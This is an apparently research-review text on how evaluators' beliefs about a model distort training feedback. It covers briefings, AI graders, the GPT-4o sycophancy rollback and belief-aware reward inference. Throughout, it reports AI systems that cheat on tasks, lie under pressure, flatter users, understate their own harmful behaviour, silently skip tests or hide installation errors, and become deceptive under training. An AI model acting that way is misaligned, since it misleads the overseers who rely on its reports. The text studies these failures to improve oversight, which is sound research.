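Karny and colleagues showed about half of their participants a chart of the traits that the model's internal activity predicted. These participants rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and trusted their chatbots more than those who did not see it (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7). But they revised their instructions no more often, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no more able to predict unintended behavior. The researchers did not ask for new trait predictions after showing the chart, so they couldn't tell whether it made people's predictions more accurate.

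Dreyfuss and Raux had more success by removing a misleading cue. In their delegation experiment, the "black box" presentation raised the share of people who chose the better helper for both types of problem from 55% to 73%, although people learned nothing more from it about how the system worked.

Biswas and colleagues found that participants' decisions to rely on the assistant depended more on how accurate they thought it was than on their confidence in themselves, so more accurate beliefs about an AI system should affect how people use it. But none of these experiments tested whether people who predict a model well also give better feedback for training it. The results do give developers a reason not to rely on evaluators' own sense of how well they understand a model, because explanations and charts can raise confidence or trust without improving predictions much.

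### Why the model's own account is a poor yardstick

Asking a model how often it skips its tests would be much easier than sampling 200 fixes. Blandfort and Pawar tested this shortcut with twelve models or model settings and nine sets of tests covering behavior such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and giving in to users who wrongly dispute an answer. They measured how often each model showed the behavior in different situations and compared these rates with several kinds of prediction.

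| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's measured behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
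| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

When asked about themselves, the models mostly described AI assistants in general. Naming the model in the question mainly made its answer more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted a rate of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. The most advanced models tested were not detectably better at describing themselves.

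Training a model on records of its own behavior helped it predict the behaviors in those records, but the training also changed how it behaved. Its answers about its behavior could then describe how it acted before the training.

Models also misjudge their own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked language models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 coding tasks before attempting it. All of them overestimated how many tasks they would solve, although most were better than chance at predicting which ones. The models gave their estimates without reasoning first, so models that reason before answering might do better.

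If a model can't be sampled for now, the measured behavior of similar models is a better substitute than the model's own account, but only for behavior that models share. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, other models' behavior predicted where a model would cheat on tasks, with a correlation of 0.89, but had no predictive value (−0.09) in one of the two tests of whether agents keep to a policy.

### Applying the test to AI graders

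A developer can ask an AI grader the same questions. The grader should get its usual instructions, but no output to grade, and estimate how often the behavior occurs. Since one answer may not be typical, the developer should ask many times in both wordings, then score the answers against the same representative sample.

The best evidence on what AI systems believe about other models also comes from Blandfort and Pawar. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a model's name and its measured behavior in some situations, then asked it to predict the model's behavior in the others. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the measured rates. The models did worse at predicting their own behavior from the same records, with a correlation of 0.19. An AI system's beliefs about another model can therefore be quite inaccurate even when it has a record of that model's behavior.

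A grader without such a record may have only its training text to go by, and that text can't describe a model that came out later, so its expectations have to come from older models or from AI assistants in general. To check for this, a developer can measure the previous version of the model too. Suppose the previous version skipped the tests in 45% of fixes and the current one skips them in 30%. If the grader's estimate is 45%, it may be out of date. But if the grader also gives 45% for coding agents in general, its estimate probably isn't based on the previous version in particular.

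When developers use a model to grade its own outputs, or those of a closely related version, asking the grader about "a capable AI agent" is better than asking it about itself, because models tend to understate their own harmful behavior. Blandfort and Pawar did not study whether this bias also makes a model's grades more lenient. A developer can test this by having the grader score the same outputs twice, once labeled as its own and once without that label.

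A grader that gives the wrong frequency when asked may not use that belief when it grades. In Lijo's experiment, a reviewer stopped checking when its instructions gave a false error rate, but a grader whose instructions mention no rate might not consider frequency at all. To find out, the developer can have two copies of the grader grade the same outputs, with the measured rate added to only one copy's instructions. If the scores barely differ, correcting the belief is unlikely to improve the feedback.

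Asking an AI system what human evaluators expect is also an unreliable substitute for asking the evaluators themselves. Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4, given ten examples, predicted which answers would change people's beliefs only moderately better than chance, and that a much smaller model trained on people's judgments did better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a language model standing in for the participants matched their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. Newer models may be better at this, but a developer would still have to survey some evaluators to check.

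## Calibrating evaluators before they rate, and again when the model changes

A developer who finds that evaluators have mistaken beliefs about a model's behavior can either hide which model produced the work, so that those beliefs can't affect the judgment, or give evaluators an accurate picture of the model. The right choice depends on whether evaluators need to know something about the model to judge the work well.

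### When to hide the model and when to describe it

If evaluators can see and check a complete answer, the model's record is irrelevant. The developer should hide the model's name and version, any accuracy figures, and other evaluators' scores.

Hiding which model did the work backfires when part of the work is hidden too, because evaluators can only guess what happened from what they know about models in general. In the earlier example, a tested fix is worth 10, an untested one 2, and an open report that proves the tests ran 9. Suppose half of the silent reports come from an agent that skips the tests in 2% of them, and half from one that skips them in 30%. An evaluator who knows both rates but not which agent wrote a report has to assume 16%, so a silent report seems worth 8.72 and they prefer open reports from both agents. That preference is right for the careless agent, but the careful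 agent's silent reports are worth 9.84, so training it to write open ones loses 0.84 per job.

| What the evaluator judges | What to tell them about the model |
|---|---|
| A complete answer they can check | Nothing |
| A report on work they can't see | How often such reports leave out a skipped step |
| Unfinished work | How often this model finishes well from similar points |
| A long answer they have time to check only in part | The error rate for this kind of task, and which checks to make first |

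Evaluators who see hundreds of outputs from one model may learn to recognize it even when it isn't named. Mixing in outputs from other models makes this harder, but it also gives evaluators a less clear idea of how any one model behaves. That does no harm when they rate complete answers, but it makes their guesses about hidden work less accurate. A project that needs both kinds of judgment should therefore use separate groups of evaluators, since people can't forget a briefing when they switch tasks.

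### Showing evaluators what the current model does

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about known limitations, such as gaps in the training data or a vehicle's unusually wide turning circle, before they compare outputs. They caution that this works only if evaluators can understand the information. They also recommend alternating between collecting comparisons and training, and showing evaluators the current policy's behavior before each new batch of comparisons. The only step this adds to the usual process is running the current model to produce examples.

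The researchers have not tested either recommendation in a full training process with human evaluators, and their driving study did not use representative samples of the car's behavior.

A random sample also has to be large enough to change a firm belief. Suppose an evaluator thinks that an agent skips the tests in 2% of its silent reports, and the true rate is 30%. The evaluator sees the logs behind 50 random silent reports, 15 of them for untested fixes. If the evaluator's initial belief has the weight of 9 earlier reports, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to about 26%. If it has the weight of 99, the estimate rises only to about 11%. Silent reports are the worse kind only above 12.5%, so this evaluator would still prefer them. People also tend to adjust less than Bayes' rule prescribes. The developer should therefore state the rate found in the full measurement as well as show examples.

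Small samples can mislead by chance. If 30% of a model's reports include an untested fix, about one in 28 random sets of 20 reports will contain two or fewer such reports, suggesting a rate of 10% or less. Evaluators who all see the same misleading set will err in the same direction, so each should get a different random set.

Letting evaluators use the model freely is easier, but it may not teach them much. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports an experiment in which 246 people read a chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would show six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated the same traits again. After the chat, their average error, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.57 to 0.64 for a helpful assistant and from 0.63 to 0.69 for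 a chatbot that played roles. People who completed two such sessions without further help became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale.

As in their earlier study of chatbot traits, Karny and colleagues took the "correct" scores from the model's internal activity, not from its outputs. One participant called a chatbot "very kind and empathetic" although its empathy score was negative on every turn. That participant may have been right about what the chatbot wrote. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that free use can raise confidence without improving accuracy than that free use makes people worse judges.

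### Written descriptions

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave participants a card that would be a good model for a written briefing. The card described an AI system that looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. It listed the system's input, output and training data, and its overall accuracy of 78% beside the human average of 72%. It also gave the accuracy for several kinds of image, such as 90% for images with more than five traffic lights and 62% for images with one to four, a difference that the overall figure alone would have hidden. All participants saw the card, so the study can't show how much it helped.

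Cabrera and colleagues tested written descriptions in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). They asked 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI system, and some had the advice plus a warning that the system did badly on certain kinds of item, for example that it was only 20% accurate on them. The researchers told everyone who had advice that the system was 90% accurate overall, although they had set its accuracy at 73%.

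On two of the three tasks, people who had advice and warnings did significantly better than people who had no advice. They did not do significantly better overall than people who had the advice without warnings. The warnings helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker, where they removed the harm done by the advice. People who had the advice without warnings did worse on these species than people who had no advice.

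With the hotel reviews, people did better than when working alone because they followed the system's mostly correct advice on items without a warning. Evaluators might likewise assume that an output without a warning needs no checking. A briefing should therefore also give rates for ordinary tasks and list the kinds of task nobody has measured. It should state each rate both ways ("skips the tests in 30 of 100 fixes and runs them in 70"), because people respond differently to an error rate and the equivalent success rate.

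### Practice with predictions

Evaluators can learn through practice that their beliefs about a model are wrong. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes a method in which people make decisions on selected examples and then learn how they and the AI system did on each. The method assumes that people start with a general rule for when to rely on the system and change it only for cases similar to the examples, which is a reason to choose examples from each area where the rule is wrong.

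In an early version of the training, people had to work out what the examples had in common. Mozannar and colleagues report that only half of them described it correctly, and that those people performed significantly better. So the researchers used software to find groups of similar cases in which people relied on the system too much or too little, and a language model to describe each group. A person judged one example from a group and learned whether they and the system were right. They then saw the description, the human and system accuracy for the group, and more examples. They repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

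Each condition of the traffic-light study had 50 participants. Those who had the system's help but not these lessons were right 77.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for those who had both, a significant improvement (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Participants who took a simpler course, which used groups found by another method and left out the descriptions, were right 80.4% of the time. That was not significantly better than no lessons, and Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task alone doesn't explain the benefit of the full course. But the two courses differ by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

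The lessons had no effect on accuracy when people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5 (74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without). The researchers suggest that people had less to learn in this task because the model was far more accurate than they were and its explanations often included expressions of uncertainty.

These studies measured how well people used an AI system's advice, not how well they gave feedback for training it. But the method suits evaluators, who can read a coding task, predict whether the model will run the tests, and then check the log.

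Selected examples distort evaluators' sense of how often something happens. Suppose a fifth of an agent's fixes involve a database, and the agent skips the tests in 80% of those and 17.5% of the rest, or 30% overall. If half of the practice examples are database fixes, evaluators will see skipped tests in about 49% of them. Policy summaries, which show people a few important moments from an agent's behavior, have the same drawback. A developer should start with random examples, label any later ones as selected, and give the measured rate for each kind of task.

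### Teaching evaluators how to judge

Evaluators who know how the model behaves may still not know how to use that knowledge in a comparison. Experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show how far instruction can change the way people compare unfinished work. Participants learned how many points each event was worth, then compared short routes by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The researchers tried to get them to judge the routes either by summed reward (the points earned so far) or by regret (which also counts the most points the vehicle could still earn).

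The first method was to display each route's score under one of these rules, without telling people to use it. The second was to teach people the rule. They learned to calculate the score, saw a worked example, and practiced with feedback on two sets of six pairs of routes. Between the sets, they learned which mistakes to avoid, such as choosing a route only because it might earn more later. The third was to change the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

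The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule. People in the comparison groups saw no scores, learned no rule and answered a neutral question.

| Method | Rule | Comparison group | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the scores | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the scores | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teaching the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
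| Teaching the rule, then changing the task | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teaching the rule, then changing the task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the scores and teaching the rule both worked in the original task. Teaching failed when people learned to judge by regret in the delivery game and then had to apply the rule in a space game with different points. They agreed with the rule more than the people who learned summed reward (6.6 against 4.8 out of 7), but rated themselves worse at applying it (4.6 against 6.0) and found it harder to concentrate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure to mental effort. They also point out that untrained people already matched the regret rule 73% of the time in the space game, so training had less room to help.

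Changing the question worked only for summed reward. The researchers also tried new questions in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge a route by the points earned and the position reached, but it raised agreement with that rule only from 67.8% to 69.4%. By another measure, it unintentionally made their choices fit the regret rule significantly better. Developers should therefore test a new wording before using it.

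These results are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. Except in the experiment that displayed the scores, each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests treated each person's roughly 50 comparisons as independent. In the first teaching experiment, the researchers also removed 9 of 19 people from the comparison group for poor understanding or inattention, but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

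Reward functions learned from the influenced choices usually led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the comparison group's choices, even where regret training had failed to carry over. The main exception was when evaluators were taught summed reward and applied it in the same game. The researchers attributed this partly to a lack of comparisons between routes that ended at different times, which learning from summed reward requires.

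In most real projects, developers can't display the scores, because they would need the reward formula that training is supposed to discover. But they can count how often the current model succeeds from a given point and show evaluators that number. They could then teach evaluators a rule such as "add what this model usually achieves from here to what it has achieved so far", instead of the regret rule, which assumes perfect play. No one has tested this approach.

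Personnel psychologists use a similar method, called frame-of-reference training, to give managers a common standard for rating employees. The managers study examples of good and bad performance, rate practice cases, and compare their ratings with an expert's. This teaches what deserves a high rating, which is useful for evaluators who rate complete answers. Evaluators who rate hidden or unfinished work also need to learn how often the particular model performs well, which this training doesn't teach.

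### Does a briefing plant the answers?

One objection to any briefing is that the developer can use it to get the labels they want. The results for summed reward give this some support, because evaluators will apparently apply a standard they only partly accept. People who learned that rule rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7, but their choices matched it 75.5% of the time.

Withholding information from evaluators doesn't solve the problem. They still bring beliefs from marketing, earlier versions of the model and other AI systems, and the developer has no record of those beliefs.

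Dandekar and colleagues consider calibration truthful if the examples shown to evaluators represent what the model actually does, as unfiltered outputs do. They call it manipulation to select examples that hide the model's failures in order to steer the labels. They argue that this takes away evaluators' ability to judge for themselves and makes the reward less reliable.

This standard is necessary, but a developer can also steer evaluators by choosing which facts to report. If the developer measures 20 behaviors and mentions only the three that make the model look careful, the briefing can mislead evaluators even if every statement in it is true. To prevent this, the developer should choose the behaviors before counting them and have someone outside the training team draw the sample. The developer should use the briefing to tell evaluators how often the model does something, and should never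 tell them which outputs to prefer.

A developer can test whether a briefing informs evaluators or suggests which answers to choose by randomly assigning who receives it and giving both groups two kinds of comparison. In the first, the work has steps that evaluators can't see. Other people who have read the full logs decide which output is better, and the briefed group should agree with them more often than the unbriefed group does. In the second, the answers are complete and anyone can check them, so the briefing should make no difference. If it does, evaluators are treating it as a hint about what the developer wants. With about 400 comparisons of complete answers per group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in how often evaluators choose a particular kind of answer. The test needs more comparisons if each evaluator's choices tend to be similar.

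### When the model changes

Feedback is supposed to change the model, so evaluators' correct beliefs about it can become wrong when the feedback works. Suppose evaluators know that the agent skips the tests in 30% of its silent reports, and they rightly prefer open ones. Further training then reduces the rate to 5%. Silent reports are now worth 9.6 and open ones are still worth 9, so continuing to prefer open reports loses 0.6 per job.

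A better model can also fail in new places. Cabrera and colleagues, citing Bansal and colleagues, warn that an update can violate users' expectations and cause new failures, and they suggest issuing new behavior descriptions with the new model. Suppose one version of an agent skips the tests in 30% of its fixes, every untested fix is to a database, and evaluators learn to check every database fix. The next version skips the tests in only 10% of its fixes, but these are all to the user interface. Evaluators who still check only database fixes now miss every untested fix, whereas before they missed none.

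An outdated picture may be worse than none if evaluators rely on it. In the second session of Karny and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw a fixed chart of the chatbot's traits, calculated before the conversation, and others saw one that changed after every message. People with the changing chart judged the chatbot's average behavior more accurately (d = 0.32, a small effect). One person with the fixed chart rated the chatbot as mildly sycophantic, almost exactly as they had predicted before the chat, although it had scored strongly toward honesty on 10 of 13 turns. The changing chart showed the same scores the researchers used to grade the answers, which may explain part of its advantage. On average, people with either chart still did better than people with none.

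How often to update the briefing depends on how fast the behavior changes and how close its rate is to the threshold. In the test example, a measured rate of 30% is 17.5 points above the threshold of 12.5%. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 6 points, which leaves room for the rate to fall by about 11. If earlier training never changed the rate by more than 5 points a week, the briefing should be safe to use for two weeks. A measured rate of 15% would be too close to the threshold for the briefing to be safe even on the first day.

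Past changes may not predict the next one, so the developer should also take a small sample from every new version before it enters the rating queue. The developer should do the same after changing the instructions, tools or mix of tasks, because these changes can alter behavior without any training. Detecting a change in the rate itself requires larger samples. With 200 outputs from each version and rates near 30%, the margin of error for the difference is about 9 percentage points. Running both versions on the same prompts usually reduces this margin.

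### The GPT-4o update

A well-documented case of a developer misjudging its own update is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

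The evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because of users' positive reactions. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

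OpenAI's account doesn't say what users believed about the model when they rated it, so it is not evidence that a belief gap caused the sycophancy. It does show that a developer can be wrong about a new version even after testing it. OpenAI didn't announce the update proactively because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. It had tested them one by one, so it could not see how they would interact, nor could it tell from users' approval how often the model flattered them. Counting how often the old and new versions agreed with mistaken users on the same prompts would have been a more direct check.

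The case also shows how quickly a briefing can go out of date. The update, the new instructions, and the return to the old version each changed GPT-4o's behavior, all in less than a week. What evaluators learned about the model on April 23 would have been wrong by April 26 and perhaps roughly right again by the end of the month.

OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and list known limitations even with small updates. Such a list would be a useful starting point for briefing evaluators. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised more ways for users to test models and give feedback before release. More testers would not have been enough in this case, because the users who tried the update liked it.

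### A calibration session

The following plan is for evaluators who compare reports on work they can't fully see. The sample sizes follow from the calculations in this section and the previous one, but no one has tested the plan as a whole.

Before the session, people who won't be rating count how often the behavior appears in 200 random outputs for each kind of task. The evaluators then go through four steps.

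| Step | What evaluators do | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Say how often they expect the behavior, before seeing any results | One question per behavior and kind of task |
| Practice | Predict what the model did, then check the log | 20 random tasks, different for each evaluator |
| Briefing | Read the measured rates and their margins, then study a few cases labeled as selected | One page and about four cases |
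| Test | Compare open and silent reports on new tasks | 20 pairs |

The evaluators' test should include some tasks for which open reports are better and some for which silent ones are. Otherwise evaluators could pass by always giving the same answer. The test should also use only kinds of task whose rates are clearly above or below the threshold. If the agent skips the tests in 10% of a sample of 200 easy fixes, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the true rate could be on either side of the 12.5% threshold. The developer would need a sample of about 550 to be reasonably sure which side it is on, or could leave easy fixes out of the evaluators' test.

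A reasonable pass mark is 16 out of 20. Someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of reaching it, and someone who answers 90% of such questions correctly has a 96% chance. A six-question test with a pass mark of five would let through 11% of people who guess. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' first teaching experiment, people's results on the last six practice pairs did not predict how well they followed the regret rule afterwards, but a study of ten people was very unlikely to detect a link.

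Evaluators who fail can repeat the practice and take a new test. Those who fail twice can still rate complete answers, which doesn't require knowing the model. Reassigning them is better than dismissing them, because a strict test can remove a large share of evaluators, and those who remain may have different tastes from those removed. For example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 33 of 60 people from their first experiment on the wording of the question.

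The calibration session takes time away from rating. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, people who learned a rule took about twice as long as those who did not. Projects with little hidden or unfinished work may do better to spend that time making all the evidence visible.

For each new version of the model, the developer checks 50 random outputs. If 15 show the behavior, the rate is probably between 17% and 43%, which is above the threshold, so evaluators who prefer open reports are still right. If 10 do, the range is about 9% to 31%, which includes the threshold, and the developer should check more outputs before collecting comparisons. When the rate has crossed the threshold, evaluators need a short refresher in which they make ten new predictions, see the old and new rates side by side, and take a new test.

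AI graders need less preparation because the developer can update the rates in their instructions with each version. An outdated rate could make a grader stop checking, as happened with Lijo's reviewer. Adding examples of past failures may help less reliably. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, some language models became less overconfident about their own abilities after failures in the same context, but others did not. AI graders should therefore take the same 20-question test after every change.

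The developer should store each label with the model version and the briefing version. If a later count shows that a briefing was wrong, the developer can find the comparisons it affected and collect them again.

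## Allowing for evaluators' beliefs in the learning algorithm

Calibration changes what evaluators believe before they rate. A developer can instead have the learning algorithm account for those beliefs by applying feedback to what the evaluator thought the model did. In the robot-hand case, an algorithm given the information that evaluators thought they saw a grasp could have rewarded real grasps. COACH accounts for evaluators' beliefs more simply, by treating feedback as relative to the learner's usual performance.

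### Working backward from two ratings

In the silent-report example, the evaluator believes that the agent skipped the tests in 2% of its silent reports. They rate silent reports at 9.84 and open ones at 9. Let $T$ be the value they place on a tested fix and $U$ the value they place on an untested one. If the developer knows the evaluator's belief, and also knows that reading the test output costs 1 point, the ratings give two equations:

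$$T - 1 = 9, \qquad 0.98\,T + 0.02\,U = 9.84$$

The first gives $T = 10$, and the second then gives $U = (9.84 - 9.8)/0.02 = 2$. Both are the evaluator's real values, even though the agent actually skipped the tests in 30% of its silent reports and the evaluator never knowingly rated an untested fix.

If the learning algorithm has access to the full logs, it can give a report that doesn't mention the tests a reward of 10 when the tests ran and 2 when they didn't. The agent then learns to run the tests every time without mentioning them. Even calibrated evaluators can't teach this behavior from the reports alone.

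The calculation must use the rate the evaluator believes, not the true rate. A developer who measured the true rate of 30% and assumed the evaluator knew it would solve $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3\,U = 9.84$ and get about 9.5 for an untested fix. In this example, if the evaluator believes the rate is $q$ and the developer assumes this belief is $\hat{q}$, the inferred loss from skipping the tests is $8q/\hat{q}$.

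| Belief the developer assumes | Inferred value of an untested fix | Inferred loss from skipping the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −6 | 16 |
| 2% (correct) | 2 | 8 |
| 4% | 6 | 4 |
| 30% | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Mistaking 2% for 1% doubles the penalty, although the two beliefs differ by only one percentage point.

Small errors in the ratings matter too. If the evaluator rates silent reports at 9.94 instead of 9.84, the inferred value of an untested fix rises from 2 to 7. At 9.74, it falls to −3. An error of 0.1 changes the inferred value by 5 because the calculation divides the error by 0.02.

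Averaging many ratings helps, but slowly. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the developer needs about 19,000 ratings of each kind of report to find $U$ to within 1 point with 95% confidence. If the evaluator believed the rate was 30%, about 64 of each would be enough. The developer therefore needs more data for the correction when evaluators trust the model more. Four ratings of fixes whose logs plainly show that the agent skipped the tests would give the same precision, and the developer wouldn't have to know what the evaluator believes.

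### Many features at once

Lang and Forré turn this kind of calculation into a general theory. They assume that evaluators think in features, such as "contains a security flaw" or "is simple". Lang and colleagues had assumed that people assign a probability to every possible course of events in a run, but Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic and such beliefs impractical to write down.

Their belief model has four parts. The first is a list of features. The second gives the true strength $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ of each feature $\omega$ in each run $\xi$. The third, the feature-belief function, gives the strength $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ that the evaluator believes each feature has after making observation $o$. The last is the set $\mathcal{V}$ of values that the developer thinks the evaluator could place on the features. If $R_\omega$ is the value of one unit of feature $\omega$, the true worth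 of a run and the evaluator's feedback are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

The developer collects the feedback, solves the second equation for the values $R_\omega$, and puts them into the first to score any run, including runs that nobody has rated.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. The developer knows how strongly each story features rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. By solving the resulting equations, the developer finds that the child likes non-linear storytelling (+2) and scariness (+1), and dislikes rule-breaking (−2) and moral lessons (−1). The four ratings are enough to predict how she will rate any other story.

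### When several sets of values fit

Different sets of values can produce the same feedback. In the test-report example, suppose the developer doesn't know how much to subtract for reading the test output. The ratings of 9.84 and 9 then fit the real values, but they also fit an evaluator who thinks tested and untested fixes are both worth 9.84 and subtracts 0.84 for reading the output. An algorithm that inferred the second set of values would not discourage skipping the tests.

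Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. Let $\Lambda$ and $\mathcal{E}$ be the matrices that turn feature values into the worth of runs and into feedback. Then

$$\text{Amb} = \{\, \Lambda R' \;:\; R' \in \mathcal{V},\ \mathcal{E}R' = 0 \,\}$$

Here $R'$ is a change in the evaluator's values that would leave all their feedback the same, and $\Lambda R'$ is the resulting change in each run's worth. If no such change alters any run's worth, the belief model is complete, and the feedback determines the true worth of every run.

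A belief model is complete if the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed they saw in various observations. So the evaluator must notice each possible kind of fault at least some of the time. Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who overlooks a vulnerability in a piece of code. If the evaluator thinks the rest of the code in the set has no vulnerabilities either, the feedback is compatible with any value they might place on vulnerabilities, even a positive one. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even though they still misjudge the first piece.

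The same remedy works for test reports. Suppose some reports openly show that the agent skipped the tests, and the evaluator rates them at 1. The two kinds of open report take the same effort to read, so the difference between their ratings, $9 - 1 = 8$, is the loss from skipping the tests. This difference doesn't depend on the evaluator's belief about silent reports.

### Belief models nobody has to write down

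In practice, developers don't know which features evaluators have in mind. Lang and Forré therefore prove that developers can use a different belief model in place of the true one if it "covers" the true one. A model does this if, for any values the evaluator might have, it can reproduce both the evaluator's feedback and the true worth of every run. A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, but if it leaves none, it gives the right answer.

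They demonstrate this on a grid of four squares, where a hand should press a button. The evaluator sees the scene only from below and doesn't care how it is oriented. A model that treats every position as different still covers the evaluator's model, and it leaves no ambiguity if it gives the same reward to positions that are rotations or mirror images of each other. Without that restriction, some ambiguity remains because positions that differ only in height look the same from below.

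To build covering models for realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Their internal activations would serve as the features. Earlier research suggests that many human concepts correspond to simple linear patterns in these activations, so a covering model might exist without anyone listing the evaluator's features. The developer would take three steps:

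1. Give the foundation model what the evaluator saw, and record its activations.
2. Fit a linear function that predicts the evaluator's feedback from those activations.
3. Give the foundation model the full run, and apply the same function to its activations to get the reward.

The first step is difficult because the activations have to reflect the evaluator's understanding, including what the evaluator would miss. Lang and Forré suggest three approaches. If the evaluator lacks only information that no one could recover from the observation, the developer can use the foundation model unchanged. Otherwise, the developer can prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier version from its training that might miss the same things. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since a model that imitates people's answers may not represent the world internally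 as people do.

Even if the same information is hidden from the evaluator and the foundation model, they may guess differently about it. If the activations reflected a 30% chance that a silent report hides skipped tests, but the evaluator believed the chance was 2%, the method would make the same mistake as the developer who inferred a value of 9.5. Another problem is that comparisons determine scores only up to a constant, so Lang and Forré's guarantee may fail when the linear function is applied to full runs instead of partial observations.

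No direct test of this proposal seems to have been published since. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) addresses a closely related problem, in which raters don't see an agent's whole history. Training for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in three tasks, and the paper's training method reduced it to nearly zero. These figures measure the agents' behavior, so they don't show whether a foundation model can reproduce evaluators' beliefs.

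### A proof of concept with simulated evaluators

Lang and colleagues gave a learning algorithm the evaluator's belief and tested it on four cases, drawn from their two software-installation examples, in which ordinary learning fails.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Ordinary learning | Learning that knew the belief | Best behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% of logs that don't mention CUDA hide a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs, showing errors |
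| CUDA, 10% | 90% of such logs hide a failure | Installs, showing errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% of logs that don't mention NumPy mean success | Skips NumPy | Default installation | Default installation |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% of such logs mean success | Detailed log | Default installation | Default installation |

The algorithm that was given the evaluators' belief found the best behavior in three of the four cases. In the NumPy cases, the feedback determined the true worth of every run, so success was to be expected. In both CUDA cases, some ambiguity remained because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The feedback therefore determined only an average value for the two kinds of run. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck.

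The test was also easier than any real application, because the algorithm knew the simulated evaluator's belief exactly and learned from exact choice probabilities rather than a limited number of noisy answers. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which some of the values that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than ordinary learning does. A developer should therefore check for ambiguity before using the correction.

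### Small errors in the assumed belief

Real developers will know evaluators' beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that this need not matter much if the true beliefs leave no ambiguity. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible run. Suppose the developer's version of it is wrong by at most $\rho$, and $\rho$ is small enough. The worth of runs that the algorithm infers, $\tilde{G}$, then satisfies

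$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \;\le\; \rho \cdot \|G\| \cdot Q\Big(\big\|(r(\mathbf{B})^{T} r(\mathbf{B}))^{-1}\big\|,\; \|r(\mathbf{B})\|\Big)$$

$Q$ is a polynomial of degree 5, and $r(\mathbf{B})$ is $\mathbf{B}$ restricted to the ways of valuing runs that some reward function could produce. The first quantity in $Q$ is large when very different values would lead to almost the same feedback. In the test-report example with a known reading cost, the corresponding quantity is about 17 for an evaluator who believes that 30% of silent reports hide skipped tests, and about 4,900 for one who believes 2% do. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weak for very trusting evaluators. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version of their own theory to future work.

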